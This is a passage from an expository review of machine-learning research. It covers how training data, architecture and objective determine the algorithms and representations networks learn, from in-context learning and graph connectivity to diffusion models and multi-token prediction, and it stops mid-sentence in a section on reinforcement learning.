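The number of tasks may be a proxy. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so can't form new circuits. As the number of training sequences grows, kernel regression first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns an approximation to ridge regression, which works best when the tasks are spread evenly in all directions. Later, it learns the finer statistics that distinguish this set of tasks from a bell curve, and these shift its predictions towards the training tasks.

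Turnbull and Simon tested whether this also applies to transformers by training them on three sets of 256 tasks with the same average and the same spread in every direction. The sets differed mainly in a fourth-order statistic related to kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformer trained on an ordinary random set began to memorise first. Reducing the statistic to 30% of its usual size delayed memorisation, and with the statistic at zero the transformer kept generalising for the whole run. Adding random tasks usually helps because a larger sample looks more like a bell curve.

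On this account, in-context learning of new tasks is an underfitted version of recall, and it can fade without any competition between circuits. This doesn't rule out competition in transformers, and Gibson and colleagues found direct evidence of it by changing the learning speeds, though on a different task.

### Strategies that share parts

Strategies can interact in ways other than competition. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label an image of a handwritten character that followed two labelled images. In-context learning appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy. The network had memorised which label belonged to the final image's class, but it could give that label only if it appeared in the sequence.

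The second layer hardly changed during this switch. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position instead. The hybrid also seems to help in-context learning get started. When the data allowed only in-context learning, the network learned it much more slowly, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended with the hybrid.

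A small change to the data stopped in-context learning from fading. In the original sequences, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character as the final image. When the researchers made it an exact copy, in-context learning persisted, and in a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of declining.

When an ability fades during training, part of it may also remain in the weights. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that a network stores memorised tasks in weight components that have little effect on its predictions overall. Performance on new tasks had fallen from its peak earlier in training, and removing these components recovered about half of the drop.

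### Graph connectivity

Training data can also select between a correct algorithm and a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. The input is a table A with a 1 for each linked pair and for each node paired with itself. The kth power of A, Aᵏ, has a positive entry exactly where two nodes are at most k links apart, so computing a high enough power solves the task. The shortcut is to count each node's links, because two nodes with many links each are usually connected in a random graph.

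A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. It got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups in which every node was linked to every other node in its group, and adding layers didn't help.

Two layers should have been enough. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer without MLPs, in which each layer keeps the earlier results h and adds a new one. Up to a constant, the new result is

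(h W hᵀ) h

where W holds the layer's weights. If W is the identity matrix and h contains Aᵐ, the product contains Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ, so each layer triples the distance covered. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, counted along the shortest path. The theorem has two parts:

- Some network with L layers is correct on every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ.
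- On sufficiently large graphs, no L-layer network with non-negative weights is correct on every graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1.

The proof of the second part has two cases. If any layer links two nodes from separate pieces of a graph, the same mistake can be reproduced in a graph that also contains a chain of length 3ᴸ + 1. If no layer does, the distance information can travel at most triples with each layer, so the ends of such a chain never interact. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, or 3², so two layers can just reach from one end to the other.

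To explain why the network learned the shortcut anyway, Ye and colleagues used the fact that the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. If each layer treats all numberings alike, W consists of blocks that mix the identity matrix I with J, a matrix of ones. Applied to A, the two parts compute different things:

A I Aᵀ = A²

A J Aᵀ = d dᵀ

The first counts two-step routes. The second is the shortcut, which scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their entries in d. Each node's entry is its number of links plus one.

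Training on disconnected graphs weakens the J part, because that part links separate pieces. Training on connected graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ strengthens it, because the I part can't link their most distant pairs of nodes. Ye and colleagues proved that when the first effect outweighs the second, the weights of the J part go to zero. The proof assumes non-negative weights of the symmetric form above and a particular loss function.

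This suggests removing training graphs whose diameter is larger than the network can handle. When these were removed for a one-layer network, which can handle a diameter of 3, the I part made up nearly 100% of the squared weights. Lowering the limit to 2 also hurt, because the network solved short chains but failed on longer ones. Including a small share of graphs beyond the network's capacity did no harm.

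The same remedy worked on an ordinary two-layer transformer. When trained only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it could solve the two chains that the original network had failed to solve. The evidence that its algorithm changed is less direct, because the researchers measured this network's accuracy without splitting its weights into the two parts.

### Texts behind a language model's abilities

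Researchers can't directly control the burstiness of web text or the number of tasks it contains, so they look for the passages that support an ability. In 2023 Xiaochuang Han and colleagues used gradients to select training texts that supported in-context learning. Further training on this small selection improved in-context learning by up to 18%. The selected texts contained more rare words than usual, which fits the importance of rare classes in the experiments with handwritten characters. They weren't especially close in topic to the test tasks.

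Removing text from the training data is a stronger test. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that in-context learning depends on parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. They found these pairs by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing them from the training data reduced accuracy on in-context tasks by 51%, compared with 2% for removing random text. The drop persisted when they excluded plain repetitions, so models learn more from these pairs than literal copying.

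Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) traced language models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning problems back to training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document counted for more or less in training. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of training text. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on different documents. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, often because they demonstrated the method in formulas or code.

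This suggests that the models learned procedures from text rather than storing individual results. But influence estimates are approximate, and they don't identify the steps a model carries out when it answers, which may differ from the procedures in its training data.

### The claim that capability lies in the dataset

In a 2023 essay James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, drew the strongest conclusion from such observations. Having trained many generative models, Betker argued that a model's behaviour is determined by its dataset and nothing else. With enough weights and training time, different architectures would converge to the same point, so the remaining choices would only affect how efficiently they get there. (The next section examines how similar trained networks really are.)

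By 2026 some researchers were calling for a theory of data because theories of architecture and training, though sophisticated, explained little about the most capable language models. They took this to suggest that the missing explanation lies in the structure of the text. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to support them only in part, because it implies that generalisation depends on the learner's inductive bias as much as on the data.

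The experiments above support this reply, since the same data can favour different algorithms in different learners. When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on 2¹³ regression tasks, longer training moved the smaller one towards ridge regression and the larger one towards recall. A graph with a diameter of 9 favours the correct algorithm in a two-layer network but the shortcut in a one-layer network. Chan and colleagues' transformer learned in context when trained on bursty sequences, but recurrent networks of the same size trained on the same sequences never did.

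Betker's condition of enough weights and training time would exclude some of these cases. But in the regression experiments, a network that fitted its training distribution perfectly would recall the tasks it was trained on and fail on new ones. The network can solve new tasks only because it doesn't fit that distribution perfectly. Web text may contain so many tasks that the two strategies hardly differ, in which case Betker could be nearly right about the function a large model computes.

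The claim is weaker for algorithms. In modular addition, placing the two inputs side by side instead of summing them can change the first layer's computation, even when the training pairs and the answers stay the same.

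## When different networks learn the same thing

Betker's claim relies on the inference that if networks with different architectures end up alike after training on the same data, the data are probably the main source of what they share. How much this inference can support depends on what "alike" means, because two networks can be equally accurate but differ in their individual outputs, their internal values or the steps they carry out.

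### Equal accuracy

The best-known comparison is between convolutional networks and vision transformers, both used for image recognition. Each early value in a convolutional network depends on a few neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can use attention to combine any patch with any other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed two to four times less computation than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers attributed this to transformers having fewer built-in assumptions about images, which they expected to be an advantage on very large datasets.

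The gap between convolutional networks and transformers later closed. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that well-designed convolutional networks matched or beat transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a huge labelled image collection, using between 400 and 110,000 processor-core hours. After further training on ImageNet, these networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best one reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

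Equal accuracy is a weak form of similarity, though. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly could err on entirely different images, and so disagree on 20% of all images.

### The same noise, the same picture

Diffusion models, which generate images, allow a much stricter comparison. During training, the network learns to estimate clean images from copies with random noise added. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little of it at a time. If the program adds no further randomness, each starting noise leads to only one image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the images they produce.

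*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven popular diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models differed in architecture, training loss and sampling method, but even the least similar pair scored 0.7 out of 1 on one measure of agreement and 0.68 out of 1 on another.

Diffusion models can learn to produce similar images even when they are trained on different ones. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, split 60,000 photographs of faces into two halves and trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each half. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. The generated faces were closer to their counterparts from networks trained on the other half than to any training photograph, which rules out copying.

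Simple statistics predict much of this agreement. Suppose a denoiser may use only linear operations. The best one then depends on just the average image and the covariance, which records how pixels vary together. Along a direction in which the images have variance λ, it multiplies the noisy image's distance from the average by

λ / (λ + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% of the deviation in a direction with variance 9, but only 9% in a direction with variance 0.1. Two large random halves of a dataset have almost the same average and covariance, so their linear denoisers are almost the same too, and the pictures these produced resembled those from the trained networks. When Wang and colleagues instead split the photographs so that the halves differed in average or variance, the networks agreed much less. Only the data changed in that experiment, so it is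 good evidence that shared statistics produce the agreement. The linear account is far from complete, however. Pictures closer to the linear prediction did agree more across halves, but the correlation was only 0.24.

The objective also matters. In other image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, rotating the starting noise does not change the overall set of pictures, so separate training runs assign different pictures to the same noise. Diffusion training prevents this by setting a target for every noisy image.

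### Measuring likeness inside the network

Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations (internal values) in each, because the neurons differ in number and order and can't be matched one by one. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this approach to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

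Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's own caption. They then counted how many of the ten images matched one of the ten captions. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share that matched. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, which Huh and colleagues took as evidence of convergence.

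A different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. The score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of inputs. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs.

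To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that chance alone seldom exceeds, and a corrected score:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score s of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

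Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million items, the score for one pair of image and text models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. The image-text score stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently.

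You, Jang and colleagues (2026), replying in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, built for each model the tree that joins all the inputs with the smallest possible total length, then compared the links across models. Agreement on the links survived the correction and generally rose with model size, so they argued that convergence isn't just local. The agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. But in a second reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is mostly another local measure.

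Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They traced this reversal to the search for the best layers, because the score expected by chance from that search varies with the models' effective dimension. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the sign of the trend. Whether representations converge globally is therefore still open, but agreement on broad categories appears in all of these studies. None of them isolates the data as the cause, because the vision and language models also differ in architecture and objective.

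### How word counts produce a circle

A more direct way to attribute a representation to the data is to derive it from the data's statistics. Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words occur near each other.

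They start with word embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word from these co-occurrences alone. Each pair of words has a score

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂))

where P₁₂ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P₁ and P₂ are their separate probabilities. The score is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The models learn the strongest patterns in the table of scores. These are its eigenvectors, lists of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them.

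Take four seasons as a small example. Suppose each has a score of 1.0 with itself, 0.2 with the seasons next to it and −0.4 with the opposite one. Assign 1 to winter, 0 to spring, −1 to summer and 0 to autumn, and multiply this pattern by the table. The entry for winter becomes

1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + (−0.4) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4

The entry for summer becomes −1.4 and the other two stay at 0, so the whole pattern has been multiplied by 1.4. The same happens to the pattern 0, 1, 0, −1, because only the gaps between seasons matter. The alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 is much weaker, with a factor of 0.2, and a constant pattern doesn't separate the seasons. With the two strongest patterns as coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in the right order, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a common scale.

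For twelve months, the patterns are a cosine and a sine. If the score C depends only on the gap between two months, then

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

where λ is the sum of C(g) cos(2πg/12) over all gaps g. The sine has the same λ, so the two patterns come as a pair and form a circle. In Wikipedia text, the scores do depend mainly on the gap. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and in a large language model. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory gives an open curve, and the models have that too. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one between musical chords that yields the circle of fifths.

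The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months.

This is probably the best case for saying that a shared representation comes from the data, since a shallow embedding model and a deep transformer learn the same shape. However, the proof covers only the embedding models. For language models, which adjust a word's representation to its context, the evidence is that the measured shapes match.

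### Why diffusion models don't just copy

Architecture has its own success in prediction, and it concerns the same diffusion models whose pictures agree so well. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce training images. Given a noisy image x, its best estimate is an average of the training images φ, in which each has a weight proportional to

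exp(−|x − φ|² / 2σ²)

This is much like the recall strategy in the regression experiments, which averages over known tasks. As the noise shrinks, the closest training image gets nearly all the weight, and the estimate moves the picture even closer to that image, so the final picture is a copy of it. Diffusion models that produce new images must therefore not be minimising their training loss.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two constraints in convolutional networks. The network estimates each pixel from a limited patch around it (locality), and it applies the same weights at every position (translation symmetry). They worked out the best possible denoiser under both constraints. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in the training images, regardless of position, and averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving more weight to better matches.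 Distant pixels can then end up matched to patches from different images, which makes the result a mosaic.

Suppose the training set has only two images, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained denoiser can produce only those two images. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the constrained one can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch, and the number of such pictures grows exponentially with their size. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the same account to models with discrete pixel values and points out how much locality reduces the number of possibilities. With two colours, there are 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, compared with about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels.

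The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to trained networks, then measured what share of the variation in the networks' pictures the formula explained (r²). The table gives the median r² for two convolutional architectures, ResNet and UNet.

| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
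| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The formula needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli fitted its patch size at each stage of generation to match the trained networks. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg regardless of how many legs the rest of the picture has.

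The faces also differ between architectures. Each pixel in the ResNet's output can depend on at most a 17 × 17 patch of the 32 × 32 image, so near the centre the network has no information about position. The UNet can use the whole image, and its faces were better structured. The 0.90 in the table comes from a version of the formula without translation symmetry, in which patches stay in their original places. For a UNet with attention, which isn't confined to patches, the original formula explained 77% of the variation on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% for the copying denoiser. This network's pictures often contained a coherent object where the formula produced only a mosaic.

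*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that networks learn to rely on nearby pixels because of the statistics of images. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, which makes them the most useful for removing noise. It would also help explain why transformers, which have no built-in restriction to small patches, generate pictures like those of convolutional networks.

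### The same circle, a different sum

Even when the data fully determine a representation, the representation need not determine the algorithm. The circle of months is a good test, because the small networks trained on modular addition also place numbers on circles and use those circles to compute. A language model could answer "what month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway round the circle.

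Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied values from the August question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their values into an addition problem led to different numbers, which wouldn't happen if the model had already reduced 15 to 3.

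The model's circles at layer 18 have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the period of 12 that would suit months. A circle for the answer month appears only around layers 22 to 25. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, contribute to sums of months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

In the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues, similar representations can also go with different functions. Two networks can have the same first matrix, and so the same hidden values, but produce different outputs because their second matrices differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient for similar function, but it defines functional similarity by what a later step could predict from the representation, whereas Braun and colleagues consider what the network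 actually outputs. Llama shows the difference between the two definitions, because a later step could use its circle of months to add by rotation, but the model adds in base ten.

### Biases that successful architectures share

Another explanation for the agreement between architectures is that they have similar inductive biases. Simon and colleagues see strong signs of this in the matching accuracy of vision networks and the matching pictures of diffusion models. Betker's inference assumes that the architectures differ in ways that affect what they learn, and they may not. For example, vision transformers apply the same weights to every part of an image, as convolutional networks do.

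The experiment with two halves of a face dataset supports this explanation. If every network had fitted its training images perfectly, each would have copied photographs from its own half, and networks trained on different halves would have produced different people. Their outputs agreed because all the networks missed the minimum of the training loss in a similar way. The data supplied the common statistics, but a shared bias made the networks rely on those statistics instead of on individual photographs.

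Such a shared bias is likely, since researchers kept the architectures in these comparisons because they worked well on images or text. Less successful designs agree with them much less. The plain network in the random-label study, for instance, was far less accurate than Inception on the same photographs. Comparing only successful architectures can't show how much they would still agree without the biases that made them successful.

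## What the training objective asks for

Language-model training sets a target for every text, the true probabilities of the next token, just as diffusion training sets one for every noisy image. This target determines what a perfect network would output, but not the steps that produce it. Real networks fall short of the target, however, and the objective can affect which steps they learn, because it penalises some errors more than others and determines what information the network has during training.

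### What cross-entropy determines

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. If a network gives the token that actually comes next a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln q. Suppose a certain text continues with "yes" 80% of the time and with "no" 20% of the time, and the network gives "yes" a probability of q. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the model gives probability q to the one whose true probability is 0.8. The average loss is then −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is 0.693 for q = 0.5, 0.500 for q = 0.8 and 0.640 for q = 0.95. Its slope is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.8. The same argument works for any number of possible tokens, so the true probabilities always give the lowest average loss.

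Next-token probabilities also determine the probabilities of whole texts. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore produce any kind of text, including solutions to problems that require planning.

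With unlimited data and a large enough network, the objective thus determines the function on every text that can occur, but not the algorithm that computes it. For example, a lookup table and a running count can both predict the parity of three bits with zero loss. A penalty on large weights can favour one of them, as the next section explains, but cross-entropy can't. Cross-entropy also sets no target for texts that never occur.

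### Tracking a hidden state

Good prediction often depends on something that the text doesn't state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats these three steps forever. Its hidden state is the step that comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the state from the bits.

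Before the first bit, each of the three states has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first bit is a 1. The process writes a 1 with certainty if a 1 is due, and half the time if a random bit is due, so these two cases have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6. They add up to 1/2, and dividing by this total gives 2/3 and 1/3. After a fixed 1 comes a random bit, and after a random bit comes a 0. The new probabilities are therefore 2/3 that a random bit is due and 1/3 that a 0 is due. In general, the update is

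η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where η lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and T gives the probability of writing the observed token while moving from each state to each other state. Shai and colleagues call η a belief state.

| Bits seen so far | 0 due | 1 due | Random bit due | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
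| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for the bit after it. That later bit is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but is 0 a quarter of the time after 1, 0. A belief state therefore contains more information than is needed to predict the next bit.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states by training one on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal values at each position to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

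A fitted map can find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal became sharper gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone.

Another process generates two random bits followed by their parity. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The transformer represented these states differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from all its layers to see this. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and were much less related to differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

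*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason for this geometry. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, so contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about everything that follows.

These experiments show what information the networks hold, but the networks could compute it in more than one way. The formula above updates the belief state one token at a time. A transformer has fixed depth, so it can't perform a long series of these updates in one pass and may instead combine the evidence in parallel. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small transformers track the log-odds of a hidden cause, using the same mechanism in different contexts. The log-odds contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so attention could collect them from many positions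 at once. The paper also notes that the theory of ideal prediction doesn't specify how a network will treat sequences outside its training data, and looks for an explanation in the architecture.

### Answers that are likely as text

Next-token training also affects tasks in which probability should play no part. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so each message has only one correct decoding. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, predicted that language models would still do better when the correct answer is likely text. It also predicted that the probability of the input would have a weaker effect, and that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones.

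The first prediction follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

P(answer) × P(input | answer)

Suppose a network's decoding is imprecise and favours the correct word over a similar one by 4 to 1, but the similar word is ten times as common in text. The combined odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of the wrong word. Exact decoding would give every wrong word a likelihood of zero, so word frequency wouldn't matter.

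GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the test with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The accuracy of o1 ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also wrote more tokens when the answer was unlikely in all four tasks tested, which included Pig Latin and reversing lists of words.

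Both models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The effect depends on the training data and the network's limits as well as the cross-entropy objective. It arises when a network has learned common text well but the cipher imperfectly. A perfect predictor would instead give the correctly decoded message a probability close to 1 wherever text reliably contains correct decodings.

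### A shortcut from seeing the answer

Next-token training can also prevent a network from learning a simple algorithm. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with graphs in which several separate paths lead away from a central node. The network reads a shuffled list of links, the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path to the goal. For example:

- Links: 7→3, 5→2, 3→6, 2→8, 5→7, 8→1
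- Start: 5
- Goal: 6
- Answer: 5, 7, 3, 6

The task is easy in reverse, because only 3 leads to 6, only 7 leads to 3, and only 5 leads to 7. But the network has to write 7 first, so it must work out the rest of the path beforehand.

In standard training, the network sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing, and here it leads to a shortcut:

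1. To predict 6, the network sees 5, 7, 3. It can find the link that starts with 3 and copy the other end, without using the goal. An induction head can do this.
2. The same shortcut predicts 3 from 7.
3. The loss on these tokens soon falls almost to zero, so they contribute almost nothing more to the gradient. The network hasn't needed to trace a path backwards.
4. Only the choice of 7 remains. Two links start with 5, so the shortcut can't decide between them, and the network must learn the whole backward search from the loss on this one token.

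The last step is hard because partial progress brings no reward. Ten candidate operations for each of three backward steps would give 1,000 combinations, and getting two of the three right would usually still lead to the wrong node. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the time to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The researchers trained transformers and Mamba on 200,000 graphs until the networks reproduced every training answer. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d for d paths, the same as picking a path at random. To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, they supplied a random neighbour of the central node as the first step. In nearly all cases the networks followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

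The networks fail because the shortcut removes most of the learning signal before they have found the general method. The architecture can learn the necessary operation, since even small networks trained from scratch could learn the task when the researchers had them write the path backwards. The minimum of the loss doesn't cause the failure either, because a perfect next-token predictor would always choose the correct first node, whose true probability is 1.

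### Other objectives on the same task

If visible answers cause the problem, hiding them should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with uninformative tokens and trained the network to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This solved some of the easier graphs, and the network learned the later nodes first, as it would if it worked backwards from the goal. But on most graphs it couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the task, also describes the remedy as inconsistent.

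A milder change is multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts the next few tokens at once, with a separate output layer for each. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary training on several tasks. In Countdown, the network has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, and in 3-SAT it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. All the networks wrote their answers one token at a time, so only their training differed.

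| Test accuracy | Next token | Next two tokens | Next seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths of five nodes | 50% | 100% | – |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

Multi-token training has benefits beyond avoiding the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, where a network can't simply follow the only link from the previous node. On these trees, ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

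The two objectives also produced different internal steps. Suppose the links are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the network must find a path from 3 to 0. In a simplified two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens, the first layer attends to the goal, 0, and the second finds the node that leads to it, 6. The network trained only on the next token showed no such pattern. The difference arises because the output layer for the second token has to predict 0. This is easy if the first transformer layer copies the goal to the current position, so that layer learns to do this before the second transformer layer has learned anything useful. Huang and colleagues proved this for the simplified network and saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

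This is the clearest evidence that a change of objective can change the algorithm, although the extra output layers also slightly change the architecture during training. The benefit also depends on the task. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) tested models on planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Predicting two tokens through an additional layer raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest.

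*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that multi-token training made next-token predictions considerably worse in a test on stories. The paper instead trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Networks trained this way solved close to 100% of the path problems for every shape of graph tested.

Masked training, which text diffusion models use, hides a random selection of tokens and has the network predict them from the text on both sides. On the path task, this sometimes hides 7 while leaving 3 visible, so the network is trained to find the node that leads to 3. Next-token training never includes such examples, because the later nodes are always hidden. But when masking hides the whole answer, the network has to solve the same difficult problem as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment with uninformative tokens.

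### Reinforcement learning and the base model

After training a base model to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The objective is the average probability of a correct answer. It constrains the model less than cross-entropy does, because a model that always answers correctly gets the full reward however it divides its probability among the correct solutions.

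This method can reinforce a correct solution only if the model has already written one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it creates new procedures or mainly makes existing ones more frequent. One way to find out is to let the base model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries, called pass@k, is

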